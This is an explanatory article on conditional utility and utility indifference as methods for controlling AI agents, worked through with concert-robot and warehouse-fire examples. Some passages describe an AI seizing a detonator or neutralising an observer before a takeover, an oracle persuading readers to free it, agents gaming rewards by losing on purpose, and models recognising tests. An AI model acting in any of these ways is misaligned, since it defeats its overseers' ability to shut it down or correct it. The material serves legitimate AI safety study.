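# Agents whose utility counts only in some worlds: how they act before and after evidence about the event

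## Background: utility, belief and the wish to make an agent act on a false assumption

A conditional utility function scores outcomes as usual if a chosen event X occurs, and gives every outcome the same score if X does not occur. An agent that maximises this function has nothing to gain or lose if X does not occur, so it chooses what an agent certain of X would choose, even if it knows that X almost never happens. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the idea from 2010 as a way of controlling artificial agents that might be cleverer than their builders. The method is attractive because it lets a designer make an agent act on a false assumption without deceiving it.

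### Worlds, events and evidence

The agents in question maximise expected utility. A world, in the sense that matters here, is a complete history: everything that happens from beginning to end, the agent's own actions included. A utility function u gives each world w a number, higher for worlds the agent prefers. Since the agent does not know which world it is in, it gives each one a probability, P(w | e, a), which depends on the evidence e it has seen and the action a it is considering. It then takes the action for which this sum, added up over all worlds, is largest:

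Σ P(w | e, a) × u(w)

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses this rule and adds a term for agents unsure of their own values. The agent's choice depends only on how its actions compare. Adding 10 to the utility of every world or doubling every utility therefore doesn't change the choice, and any part of the sum that is the same for every action can be ignored.

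Present AI systems have no utility function that a programmer can open and edit. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likens the model of an agent with such a function to the textbook exercise of a perfect sphere rolling down a perfectly smooth slope. Someone who cannot handle the idealized case will have more trouble with a real one.

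An event X happens in some worlds and not in others. Its indicator, I_X, is 1 in worlds where X happened and 0 in worlds where it did not, so the indicator's expected value is the probability of X. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) also allow values between 0 and 1, because an agent's full record of observations and actions may not settle whether X happened.

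The conditional probability of S given T is P(S and T) / P(T). Computing it amounts to removing the worlds where T is false and rescaling the probabilities of the remaining worlds so that they sum to one. Bayesian updating is the same operation with the agent's latest observation as T.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's running example illustrates Bayesian updating. A robot at the door of a concert gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink. Half the guests are adults, and two-thirds of adults look adult, as do one-third of minors. When a guest looks adult, the robot weighs 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for "adult" against 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for "minor", which gives a probability of 2/3 that the guest is an adult. It hands over a wristband. Staff then check one guest in a hundred at random and correct any mistake, but they make no correction for this guest. That would always happen with an adult and 99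 times in 100 with a minor. Because both hypotheses predict the observation almost equally well, the probability that the guest is an adult rises only slightly, to 200/299, or about 0.669.

Such an agent also cannot plan to push its own beliefs in a chosen direction by making an observation. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that a guest is an adult, and half the guests look adult. Its probability will rise to 2/3 if the guest looks adult and fall to 1/3 if not, so the average is still 1/2. Armstrong calls this property "conservation of expected evidence".

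### Why a designer might want a false assumption

The same robot works at the bar later in the evening. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, loses a point when staff catch it making a mistake at the door, and loses a point whenever it asks a guest for identification. A robot that maximises the total gives everyone a wristband. For a guest who looks under age, the expected penalty is 2/3 × 1/100, less than a hundredth of a point, while the wristband is worth nearly a point at the bar.

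Suppose instead that the robot treated a staff check as certain. Giving the young-looking guest a wristband would then be worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 of a point and withholding it would be worth zero, so the robot would withhold it. The manager wants the robot to act as though staff will check every guest, but wants to keep paying for checks on only one guest in a hundred.

Most cases in this literature have higher stakes. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an observer with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that knows about the detonator has a reason to seize it, or to deal with the observer, before doing anything suspicious. An earlier blog post by Armstrong, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, gives illustrative numbers. A takeover that leaves the observer alone fails 1% of the time for reasons unrelated to the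 explosives, while one that first neutralises the observer has more steps and fails 2% of the time. An AI that acted as if the explosives could never go off would pick the simpler plan, and the explosives would then very probably stop it. A reader objected that such an AI would still avoid alarming the observer, who might have other ways to shut it down, such as calling the power plant. Armstrong conceded that the example was not ideal and suggested others. The extent to which capable agents would resist shutdown is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for such resistance needs further assumptions about agents' goals and more evidence than experiments have so far supplied.

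One of the alternatives was an oracle, an AI confined to answering questions. Its makers worry that it will choose answers for their effect on the reader, in the extreme case to persuade the reader to release it. An oracle that acted as if nobody would ever read its answer would have no reason to do this.

A further motive for making an agent act on a false assumption has since become practical. Developers test language models for bad behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) explain in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that one remedy is to make the model believe something false during the test, for example that it is not being tested.

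### Planting the belief, or changing the values

The direct way to get an agent to act on a false assumption is to make the agent believe it. Armstrong's 2015 paper gives two reasons against telling an AI that nobody will ever push its off-button. First, "nobody will ever push the button" is complicated and hard to define in basic terms. Second, it means giving false information to something that may be far more intelligent than its makers, with effects that are difficult to predict.

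The comments under the 2010 blog post illustrate the second reason. One reader proposed leaving the AI's utility alone and editing its prior, the probabilities it starts with, by setting the probability of every world in which the explosives go off to zero and scaling up the others so that the total is still one. Armstrong agreed that the AI would behave the same way, "at the cost of making the AI believe impossible things". A capable AI might work out that people had tampered with its prior, and why. It would still prefer survival to destruction, so it would have a motive to repair the prior. Another problem arises if the "impossible" event occurs. Bayes' rule can only rescale probabilities, and a probability of zero stays zero however it is rescaled, so an oracle with a prior of zero on anyone reading its answers has no coherent way to update on learning that someone has read one.

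False beliefs also lead to other false beliefs. Another commenter suggested telling the AI that nothing will destroy it, then noticed that the AI might conclude that no meteor will hit the Earth, since a meteor would destroy it. If the belief covered only destruction by people, the AI might give everyone its off-switch, expecting this to please them and do no harm.

Experiments on language models partly support these worries. The usual technique, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on many fabricated articles and textbook passages that treat the false claim as true. Sutradhar and Roger tried to get the same result with fewer resources by training one small model to believe whatever claim appears in a marked place in its prompt. On simple questions about claims absent from its training, the rate at which the model acted on the claim as its own knowledge rose from 0.09 to 0.86 after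 training on ten thousand other claims. But when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it stood by the claim less often than models that had gone through document training on that one claim. When the claim concerned events after the end of its original training data, the model tended to identify the prompt as the source. When it did believe the claim, it invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated, which is a small-scale example of the spreading that the commenter feared.

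An agent's ability to detect the deception may matter less than Armstrong supposed, at least for now. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models hold implanted facts, reports that its original Llama model rated the planted documents in many subject areas as highly artificial but still updated its beliefs on them. Unlike that model, though, the agent in Armstrong's argument reasons about its own beliefs and has something to gain from correcting them.

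The alternative is to leave the agent's beliefs accurate and alter what it values. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare two gamblers. One believes that a coin can only land tails, and will bet on tails at any odds. The other has no such belief, but it receives the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, whatever it bet. It too will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet does not reduce its reward. Nobody could tell the two apart from their bets alone. If the coin lands heads, though, the first gambler has seen something it believed impossible, whereas the second has seen something it knew might happen. The second gambler has no false belief to discover, or to distort its other beliefs about coins and the people who toss them.

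The second gambler still behaves like someone who holds the false belief. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* recounts how proposals for a safe shutdown button repeatedly turned out to be equivalent to making the agent believe that nobody can press it, and how an agent able to influence whether the button is pressed could exploit that.

### From indifference to counted and ignored worlds

Armstrong's first proposal, in a 2010 report, takes an event X with two outcomes, 1 and 0, and groups together worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, it leaves the utility of the X = 0 worlds unchanged and shifts that of the X = 1 worlds by a fixed amount, so that both sides have the same average utility. This preserves the differences in utility among the X = 1 worlds in a group, but the agent gains nothing by making either outcome more likely. Armstrong called this utility indifference,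 a name that now covers the whole family of methods.

The grouping fixes a flaw that the philosopher Nick Bostrom found in a cruder version, which averaged over all worlds at once. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. Two have X = 0 and are worth 2 and 0, and the other two have X = 1 and are worth 0 each. Balancing the averages raises the value of each X = 1 world to 1. If the agent then learns something that rules out the second world of each pair, the remaining worlds are worth 2 and 1, so the agent is no longer indifferent to X. Grouping worlds that share a history up to X prevents this, because nothing the agent observes before X distinguishes them.

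In early 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, reported that it had sponsored a solitary retreat for Armstrong to think up new ways of controlling AI. MIRI counted sixteen ideas of varying polish, which he wrote up as blog posts under the heading *New(ish) AI control ideas*. In one of them, dated 5 March 2015, he dropped the balancing and gave the same constant value to every world in which a very rare physical accident does not happen. In this accident, which he called a thermodynamic miracle, the random motion of molecules overwrites a signal in a wire. In a post of 10 June, he considered the case of a president's death.

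Two years later, Armstrong and O'Rourke sorted the methods by three goals, which the concert robot can illustrate. The first is event-dependent rewards, where the robot's reward for serving a drink should depend on whether the guest has a wristband, without giving the robot a motive to hand out wristbands. The second is effective disbelief, where the agent behaves as if some event could never happen. For example, the robot acts as if staff never let a guest pass unchecked. The third is seamless transition, where the robot should do its door job properly until it moves to the bar, without letting the bar job influence its decisions at the door.

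Conditional utility belongs to the second goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that it works for events they call unriggable, whose probability, after any history, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. In symbols, the agent maximises

U(w) = I_X(w) × u(w) + (1 − I_X(w)) × c

where u is the utility function the designer started with and c is any constant. Worlds where X happens are the counted worlds: there U equals u, and what the agent does can make a difference. Worlds where X fails are the ignored worlds, and there U is c regardless.

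The formula allows X to be rare or common. Suppose an oracle's answer travels through a channel that erases it once in a billion times. If X is "the channel erases the answer", the oracle ignores nearly every world, almost certainly including the real one, and writes as if nobody will read its answer. If X is "the answer gets through", it ignores only the one-in-a-billion accident and writes as if someone were certain to read it. Armstrong pointed out in 2015 that swapping the two outcomes reverses the agent's behaviour, even though the channel and the oracle's beliefs about it stay the same. The probability of X does not affect what the oracle writes, as long as it is above zero and the oracle cannot change it.

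## The construction: constant utility wherever the condition fails

A short calculation shows why the odds on the channel make no difference to what the oracle writes. Let an agent with the conditional utility U consider an action a. (The agent's evidence stays the same throughout the comparison, so the notation leaves it out.) Splitting the expected utility of a according to whether X happens gives

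EU(a) = P(not X | a) × c + P(X | a) × E[u | X, a]

Every ignored world has utility c, so together they contribute c times their total probability to expected utility. E[u | X, a] is the average of u over the counted worlds, weighted by their probabilities conditional on X. These conditional probabilities are the agent's as-if weights. They only describe how the agent chooses, and it still believes the original probabilities.

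Now suppose that P(X | a) is the same number p for every action. The difference between any two actions a and b is then

EU(a) − EU(b) = p × (E[u | X, a] − E[u | X, b])

The constant c cancels because the expected utility of both actions includes the term (1 − p) × c. The remaining difference is multiplied by p, which is positive and so cannot change its sign. The best action is therefore the one with the highest E[u | X, a], which an ordinary u-maximiser would also choose if it were certain of X.

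Suppose the oracle's channel erases one answer in a billion, and X is the erasure. Before the oracle sends an answer, an automatic marker scores its drafts, giving 0.9 to one and 0.6 to another. Sending the better draft raises expected utility by only 0.3 billionths of a point, but an ideal maximiser acts on any difference, however small, so it sends that draft.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's coin analogy works the same way when money is added. Suppose a bet on a fair coin pays £1 on tails and costs £1,000 on heads, and let u be the money won. An ordinary gambler declines, since the bet is worth 50p − £500 = −£499.50 on average. A gambler who is certain of tails accepts and expects to gain £1. A third gambler has utility u on tails and a constant c on heads. For this gambler, accepting is worth c/2 + 1/2 and declining is worth c/2, so it accepts too. If the coin landed tails only once in a million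 tosses, the advantage of accepting would shrink to a millionth of a unit, but the third gambler would still accept, knowing that it would almost certainly lose £1,000.

### Why c can be any number

If the agent cannot change the probability of X, the value of c has no effect on which action it prefers. The agent gets c when X fails, whether or not it acts, so its choice depends only on the payoffs u assigns when X holds. With c at a million, the coin gambler values accepting at 500,000.5 and declining at 500,000. With c at minus a million, the values are −499,999.5 and −500,000. Accepting is better by half a unit in both cases. A common misreading of the formula is that c must be low, and lower still when p is tiny, because the agent will act only if p × u exceeds c. This mistakes c for the payoff for doing nothing. If the agent can change the probability of X, c does matter, and a low c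 does harm because it gives the agent a reason to make X happen.

The principle behind this predates the work on AI. It is the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms for rational choice under uncertainty that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. It requires that if two options have the same consequences in some state of the world, a person's preference between them should depend only on the other states. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate it with a race between three horses. One bet pays $100 only if horse A wins, and another pays $100 only if horse B wins. If both bets are changed so that they also pay $100 if horse C wins, anyone who preferred the bet on A should still prefer it, because the change adds the same amount to both.

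Pawitan and Lee mention a closely related postulate. In a payoff table with one row for each option and one column for each state, adding a constant to every entry in a column should not change the ranking of the rows. Raising c does this to the columns for the ignored worlds.

### Unriggable events and Theorem 13

So far the agent has made a single choice. Most agents act many times and observe things in between, so Armstrong and O'Rourke compare policies. A history h is the sequence of observations and actions so far, and a policy π is a rule that fixes the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, after every history. Write P(X | h, π) for the probability that X happens if the agent follows π from h onwards. The event X is unriggable if, for every history h and every pair of policies π and π′,

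P(X | h, π) = P(X | h, π′)

The words "every history" exclude an event that the agent cannot affect at the start but could affect later, after learning something useful. The probability of X can still change as evidence comes in. At the concert, "staff check this guest" is unriggable because its probability is one in a hundred whatever the robot does at the door. "This guest has a wristband" is riggable because the robot hands out the wristbands.

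Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 13 concerns an event Z that the designer wants the agent to disregard, so here Z means that X fails. According to the theorem, if Z is unriggable, an agent that maximises a reward R and acts as if Z were impossible behaves just like an agent with accurate probabilities whose reward is a constant c if Z happens and R if it does not.

The proof writes down what each agent maximises and compares the two, with u here in place of R. The disbelieving agent multiplies the probability of each complete history w by I_X(w), which removes the ignored worlds, and then rescales. It values a policy at

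D(π) = [Σ P(w | h, π) × I_X(w) × u(w)] / [Σ P(w | h, π) × I_X(w)]

The denominator is the probability of X given h and π. Because X is unriggable, this is the same number for every policy, and it can be written p(h). The agent with accurate beliefs and conditional utility values the policy at

V(π) = Σ P(w | h, π) × [I_X(w) × u(w) + (1 − I_X(w)) × c]

The terms containing c add up to (1 − p(h)) × c, which again is the same for every policy. The terms containing u are the numerator of D(π), and so they equal p(h) × D(π). Putting these together,

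V(π) = p(h) × D(π) + (1 − p(h)) × c

If p(h) is above zero, V and D rank all policies in the same order, so the same policies maximise both. The argument works for any history, so the two agents also agree at every later stage where X is still possible. If several policies tie for best, they tie for both agents, but the agents might break the tie differently. The proof doesn't require I_X to be exactly 0 or 1, so it also covers events the agent never learns the truth about.

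### Indifference as a problem for economists

Economists had come across the same equivalence decades earlier, as a problem of measurement. Savage's theory infers a person's probabilities from the bets they would accept. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, pointed out that a person may be indifferent between options that differ only in one state either because they give that state a probability of zero or because they value every prize equally in it.

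Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, discusses a case that Robert Aumann first sketched in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks the two outcomes equally likely. If she dies, nothing will matter to him, so every sum of money has the same utility c in that event. He will therefore stake any amount on her recovery. His wife, wanting an expert opinion, has a decision theorist infer his beliefs from his bets by Savage's method, and the decision theorist concludes that he is certain she will live. Mr Smith's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the decision theorist has no sign that anything is wrong. Baccelli adds that the bets do not determine the probability of such an event. The decision theorist could give Mrs Smith's death some other probability and still account for every bet by making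 Mr Smith's utility constant in that event.

Savage called an event null if the decision maker is indifferent between all options that differ only when it occurs. Pawitan and Lee read this as an event the person does not care about, which need not be impossible. Their example is someone who does not write a will because he does not care what happens to his wealth after he dies. But Baccelli points out that Savage's theorem still assigns every null event a probability of zero, and he proposes separate names for the two cases. An event is cognitively null if the person thinks it will not happen, and conatively null if nothing that could happen in it makes a difference to the person. Armstrong's device makes the ignored worlds conatively null without changing their probabilities. The indifference that prevents Mrs Smith from learning her husband's opinion is useful to a designer who wants an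 agent to act on an assumption it knows to be false.

If Mr Smith could affect the operation, his choices could distinguish him from a husband who was sure his wife would recover. Karni and Schmeidler observe that people often reveal how they value different states by acting to change the probabilities, as a traveller does who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. If Mr Smith would rather have his wife alive, he will pay for a better surgical team, while a husband sure of her recovery would see no point in paying. Theorem 13 holds only for unriggable events because an agent that can influence X could reveal its preferences in the same way.

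### What the theorem requires

Whether X is unriggable depends on the agent's estimates. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true probabilities, but warn that if its estimates differ from them, the designer must apply the method to the estimates. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it can influence a coin flip by singing may have a reason to sing.

Unriggability also leaves the agent some room for manipulation, because it fixes the probability of X but not which worlds X picks out. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in agents that learn what to value while already acting on it. They call such a learning process unriggable if no policy can shift the reward function that the agent expects to end up with. They call it uninfluenceable, a stronger condition, if the reward function depends only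 on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter.

Their example of the gap is a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white and gets a reward if white wins, or plays black and gets a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The probability of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

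A conditional utility can fail in the same way. Let X be "the agent has the reward for a white win", and let u be 1 if white wins. The swap makes the agent play black in the counted worlds, so it can make white win by playing badly instead of having to win as white itself. Theorem 13 still holds, since an agent that took X for granted would also make the swap, but this is not what the designer wanted. The problem doesn't arise if X is a physical accident that the agent cannot influence, because the agent's choices then don't affect which worlds are counted.

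Utility in the ignored worlds must also be exactly constant, so the constant has to replace everything the agent gained or lost in them, including before the outcome of X. Rewards in machine learning usually arrive step by step, so an agent may have collected some before anyone knows whether X happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead assign a single reward to each complete history, a non-standard choice that they say some of their methods need.

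Finally, p(h) must be above zero. If it is zero, V(π) equals c for every policy, so the agent has no preferences. For the disbelieving agent the problem is worse, because its formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Armstrong noticed a similar division in his 2010 proposal, where an agent that worked out in advance that one outcome of X was impossible would have to adjust its utilities by an average over no worlds. He recommended tying X to a quantum measurement or, failing that, to a coin toss in a chaotic environment. The probability of a quantum outcome stays the same until the measurement, whereas if the probability of X reflects only the agent's ignorance, a clever agent may work out early that X was never possible.

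### The concert robot in full

Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot meets all these conditions, and the model is small enough to solve by hand. As before, half the guests are adults, looks correctly indicate age two times in three, and staff check one guest in a hundred. The points are the same too, except that in the full model the robot also loses a point for serving a guest without a wristband.

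Suppose the robot simply maximises its points. If it judges honestly, it gives wristbands only to guests who look adult. It is wrong a third of the time and staff notice one mistake in a hundred, so it loses an average of 1/300 of a point per guest at the door. Half the guests get wristbands, and serving them earns an average of half a point per guest. The total is 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300 of a point per guest.

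If the robot gives everyone a wristband, it makes a mistake with every minor, and staff catch it with probability 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200. If caught, it loses a point and sells no drink; otherwise it gains a point at the bar. Its expected total is 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100, about twice what it earns by judging honestly.

In this version, the points count only if staff check the guest, and otherwise the robot receives a constant c. X is the check, which has a probability of 1/100. Armstrong and O'Rourke set the constant to zero. In the worlds that count, staff correct every mistake, so all the adults and none of the minors reach the bar with a wristband. Giving out extra wristbands therefore no longer increases drink sales, and the robot earns an average of half a point per guest at the bar whatever it did at the door. The door policy affects only the robot's losses at the door, which average 1/3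 of a point for honest judgement, 1/2 for giving everyone a wristband and a full point for asking everyone for identification. The table gives the expected points per guest for two values of c, to show that the ranking of the policies does not depend on c.

| Policy at the door | Ordinary points | Points if staff are certain to check | Conditional, c = 0 | Conditional, c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
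| Judge by appearance | 149/300 | 1/6 | 1/600 | 99 + 1/600 |
| Wristbands for everyone | 99/100 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Ask everyone for identification | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/200 | 99 − 1/200 |

Honest judgement does best in all three columns on the right. The robot is still wrong about a third of its guests because it can judge them only by their looks, but it no longer has a reason to act against its best guess. Its beliefs about staff are also accurate. It knows that nobody will check 99 guests in 100, and that it will earn nothing for how it treats those guests.

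The robot also behaves properly at the bar, where it has some evidence about whether a check took place. Suppose it gave an adult-looking guest a wristband and nobody intervened. Staff may have checked the guest and found nothing to correct, or they may not have checked at all. The probability of a check has fallen from 1/100 to 2/299, about 0.67%, but this is still enough to determine the robot's choice. In the worlds that still count, serving a guest with a wristband gains a point and serving one without loses a point, so the robot serves the guests with wristbands. It would have no preference about serving a guest if it could see that staff had let that guest through unchecked, but it does not know this in any history in the model.

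A small oversight in the reward would undo the result. Suppose the manager also rewarded the robot with a hundredth of a point for every wristband it gave out, whether or not staff checked the guest. Giving a wristband to a young-looking guest lowers the robot's expected conditional reward by 1/300 of a point, but the bonus is three times as large, so the robot would go back to giving wristbands to everyone.

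With ordinary rewards, if staff check a fraction q of guests, giving a young-looking guest a wristband earns the robot 1 − 4q/3 points on average, and withholding it earns nothing. The robot therefore judges honestly only if staff check more than three-quarters of guests. With the conditional reward, checking one guest in a million would be enough.

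## What evidence does to the agent's choices

The concert robot can be unsure of something and still act as if it were certain. Suppose it has given a wristband to an adult-looking guest and nobody has taken it away. The robot's belief that the guest is an adult stays at about two-thirds. But in the counted worlds, staff checked this guest and would have removed a minor's wristband, so a guest who still has one must be an adult. The robot's as-if weight on "adult" therefore rises from two-thirds to one.

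### The updated rule

Let e stand for everything the agent has observed so far. Splitting expected utility according to whether X happens gives the same expression as before, with e added throughout:

EU(a | e) = P(not X | e) × c + P(X | e) × E[u | X, e, a]

Because X is unriggable, P(X | e) is the same for every action. As long as this probability is above zero, the agent chooses the action with the highest E[u | X, e, a]. Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem already covers this case.

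Evidence changes two things in this expression. It changes P(X | e), which has no effect on the choice. It also changes the relative weights of the counted worlds, and this does affect the choice. If H is some hypothesis about what is going on, such as "the alarm is faulty", its as-if weight after the evidence is

P(H | X, e) = P(H | X) × P(e | H, X) / P(e | X)

This is Bayes' rule applied within the counted worlds. If two hypotheses both imply X, the ratio of their as-if weights always equals the ratio of their true probabilities. The agent therefore learns normally about everything except whether X holds. Similarly, Baccelli notes that if a person doesn't care what happens in certain events, and their utilities raise no other complications, we can't infer from their choices the probabilities they assign to those events, but we can infer the ratios between the probabilities they assign to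 all the others.

An observer can predict how such an agent will respond to evidence without knowing whether it disbelieves in the ignored worlds or doesn't care about them. Wakker and Zank showed in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (1999) that Bayesian updating remains possible when utility depends on the state of the world, even without specified prior probabilities. To predict this agent's choices, the observer can take its preferences from before the evidence, drop the worlds that the evidence rules out, and leave the rest unchanged.

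### An illustration: the warehouse fire

In this invented example, an agent looks after a warehouse at night. Its designer has a separate system for fires and doesn't want the agent to spend money on them, so the agent's utility is constant in every world where a fire breaks out. X is therefore "no fire breaks out tonight", which has a probability of 0.999. The agent can't start or prevent a fire.

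The warehouse has an alarm, which sounds with probability 0.95 if there is a fire and 0.01 if there is not. It also has a camera, which shows flames with probability 0.9 if there is a fire. If there is no fire, the camera shows flames only if an intruder has fed it faked footage, which has a probability of one in a million. The two devices are independent conditional on whether there is a fire.

Suppose first that the night is quiet. The silent alarm is evidence for X and lowers the agent's belief in a fire from 0.1% to about 0.005%. Its as-if weight on fire is zero, so its beliefs and as-if weights are now closer together. In general, for any event A,

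P(A | e) − P(A | X, e) = P(not X | e) × [P(A | not X, e) − P(A | X, e)]

The difference in square brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the gap between a belief and the matching as-if weight is at most P(not X | e). As evidence for X accumulates, the agent comes to behave like an ordinary u-maximiser with the same information. The two might still disagree about a small risk with very high stakes. For example, an ordinary maximiser would insure against a 1% chance of disaster in a world that the conditional agent ignores. They are guaranteed to agree whatever the stakes only when X is certain.

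Now suppose the alarm sounds. The probability of a fire and an alarm is 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095, and the probability of an alarm without a fire is 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999. The agent therefore believes there is a fire with probability 0.00095/0.01094, or about 8.7%. If the camera then shows flames, the agent multiplies the first probability by 0.9 and the second by one in a million, which makes a fire about 86,000 times as likely as no fire. The table compares these beliefs with the as-if weights.

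| What the agent has observed | True belief: fire | True belief: no fire | As-if weight on fire | Where the as-if weight lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0 | No fire, with a 1% chance of a false alarm |
| The alarm sounds | 8.7% | 91.3% | 0 | Faulty alarm |
| The alarm sounds and the camera shows flames | 99.999% | 0.001% | 0 | Faulty alarm and faked footage |

Suppose calling the fire brigade costs £1,000 and saves £50,000 of stock if there is a fire. An agent that maximised money would call once the probability of a fire passed 2%, so it would call as soon as the alarm sounded. The conditional agent never calls, because the call wastes £1,000 in every counted world. It sends a technician to repair the alarm instead, which is reasonable in itself because the alarm is probably faulty.

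Suppose that sending a guard costs £100 and saves £2,000 if there is an intruder to catch. When the camera shows flames, the agent sends the guard to look for whoever faked the footage, even though it knows that such a person almost certainly doesn't exist and that the guard is almost certainly walking into a fire. The possibility of a fire cannot affect its choice, so it gives all the weight to the best remaining explanation, which is that an intruder faked the footage.

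People reason in a similar way when they think the obvious explanation of some data is very unlikely. *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the physicist E. T. Jaynes's textbook *Probability Theory*, discusses an experiment in which a woman reportedly guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100. Chance alone would give about 7,420, and the excess was more than 25 standard deviations. If chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, the report would make telepathy practically certain. But Jaynes also considers errors in the records, a hidden mirror, selective reporting and fraud. He thinks each of these was more probable than telepathy before seeing the data, and they explain the figures equally well. He therefore suspects deception more strongly when the result is harder to explain by chance.

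Jaynes sets telepathy aside because he has good reason to think it improbable. The warehouse agent sets fire aside without such a reason, so it acts on explanations that it knows are far less likely. These explanations also depend on probabilities that nobody is likely to have estimated with care, and an error in one of them can change what the agent does while barely changing what it believes. Suppose the designer had allowed for a training film left playing on the camera's channel, and had made this a hundred times as likely as an intruder. The agent's belief in a fire would fall only from 99.999% to about 99.9%, but it would no longer send the guard, because it would act as if the film were the likely cause.

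Further evidence of the fire makes the problem worse. If the guard reports heat and smoke, the agent acts as if the guard is lying or confused. If the owner finds ashes in the morning, it acts as if someone staged the scene. *The president didn't die*, a post in Armstrong's series of control ideas, describes an AI that believes a falsehood and has to imagine an ever larger conspiracy to explain the contrary evidence. The conditional agent doesn't believe in a conspiracy, but it acts as that AI would. Better sensors don't help, because they sooner rule out the ordinary worlds where the agent's utility counts and leave only the bizarre ones.

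### Conclusive evidence

If the agent learns something that could not happen in any counted world, P(X | e) is zero. Every action then has the same expected utility, so maximising expected utility doesn't determine which one the agent will take.

An agent whose options are all equal is not switched off and may still act. A program that takes the first action on its list will do so even if that action is harmful, while one that breaks ties at random might do anything it is able to do. A designer who wants the agent to stop at this point has to specify that separately, for example by adding a rule that it does nothing when all its options are equal. Without such a rule, any small reward the designer forgot to make constant will determine what the agent does.

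The literature mostly excludes this case. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a related method, the causal counterfactual, which lets people steer an agent through an event that the agent could otherwise manipulate. It uses two auxiliary events that the agent cannot influence, and its definition requires that at least one of them has a nonzero probability after any history. In the concert model, these events are a staff check on an adult and a staff check on a minor, and the robot can never be certain that neither has happened.

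*Human Control* (2023) imposes a similar condition on another form of utility indifference. It guarantees that an agent will follow shutdown instructions only if, among other conditions, the agent's prior gives a nonzero probability to every instruction a person might issue. An instruction with zero probability would require an average over no worlds, the same problem as in Armstrong's 2010 proposal.

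An agent that allows for faulty sensors and forged messages will seldom be certain that X is false, so in theory the tie should be rare. In a computer, rounding may cause it earlier. A standard floating-point number holds about sixteen significant digits, so if c is a million, rounding erases any difference in expected utility much smaller than a ten-billionth. Each new piece of evidence against X shrinks these differences. The value of c can therefore affect the agent's choices in a program, even though it doesn't in the mathematics. Setting c to zero avoids this particular problem, as does comparing values of E[u | X, e, a] directly.

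The timing of X can also avoid the problem. An oracle whose channel may erase its answer finishes writing before the erasure could happen. If nothing it sees before then is evidence about the erasure, it never has to act on evidence about X. The warehouse agent has a harder problem because it must keep working after the alarm sounds.

### Why the agent will not pay to learn whether X holds

Information is usually worth having before a decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out a proof of this that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched in the 1920s. If information is free, deciding after receiving it has at least as high an expected utility as deciding now. The expected utility is higher if the information has any chance of changing the decision for the better, and the same if one action would be best whatever the agent learned.

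For a conditional agent, information about X alone is always worthless in this sense. Let M be the highest value of E[u | X, e, a] that any action achieves. If the agent decides now, its expected utility is

P(X | e) × M + P(not X | e) × c

Suppose the agent learns whether X holds, and nothing else, before it acts. If X holds, it takes the action it would have taken anyway and expects utility M. If X fails, it gets c whatever it does. The probabilities of the two answers are P(X | e) and P(not X | e), so its expected utility is the same as it would be without the information.

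Skyrms explains the general result with a graph. A straight line shows each action's expected utility at every probability of the event. The best action at any probability is the one with the highest line, so the upper edge of the graph bends where the highest lines cross. The value of information is the vertical gap between this edge and a straight line joining its two ends. For a conditional agent, all the lines start from the same point, c, where the probability of X is zero, and never cross again. The upper edge is therefore a single straight line, and the gap is zero everywhere.

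After the alarm in the warehouse, the money-maximising agent would pay up to about £913 to find out for certain whether there was a fire, because if there was none, it would save the cost of calling the brigade. The conditional agent would pay nothing, because in the counted worlds the fee would make it worse off and the answer would not help it.

The conditional agent will still pay for information that helps it in the counted worlds. It would pay the same price for any signal as an agent certain of X, because P(X | e) multiplies both the benefit and the cost. After the alarm, the money-maximising agent would pay about £488 to see the camera's picture, while the conditional agent would pay about a fifth of a penny for the one-in-a-million chance of discovering an intruder.

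The conditional agent has no interest in learning whether there is a fire, but it also has no reason to avoid a free report or to stop other people from investigating. It will give up its means of finding out for any small gain. If the smoke alarm uses electricity and serves no other purpose, the agent will switch it off to save money, because it cares only about worlds without a fire, where the alarm is useless.

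Good's theorem assumes that gathering information doesn't alter the facts being investigated. Skyrms illustrates the exception with a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it is dry because he has just lit it to check. If a way of looking for a fire could also start one, X would no longer be unriggable, and the value of c would affect whether the agent looked.

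### Plans that stay the same over time

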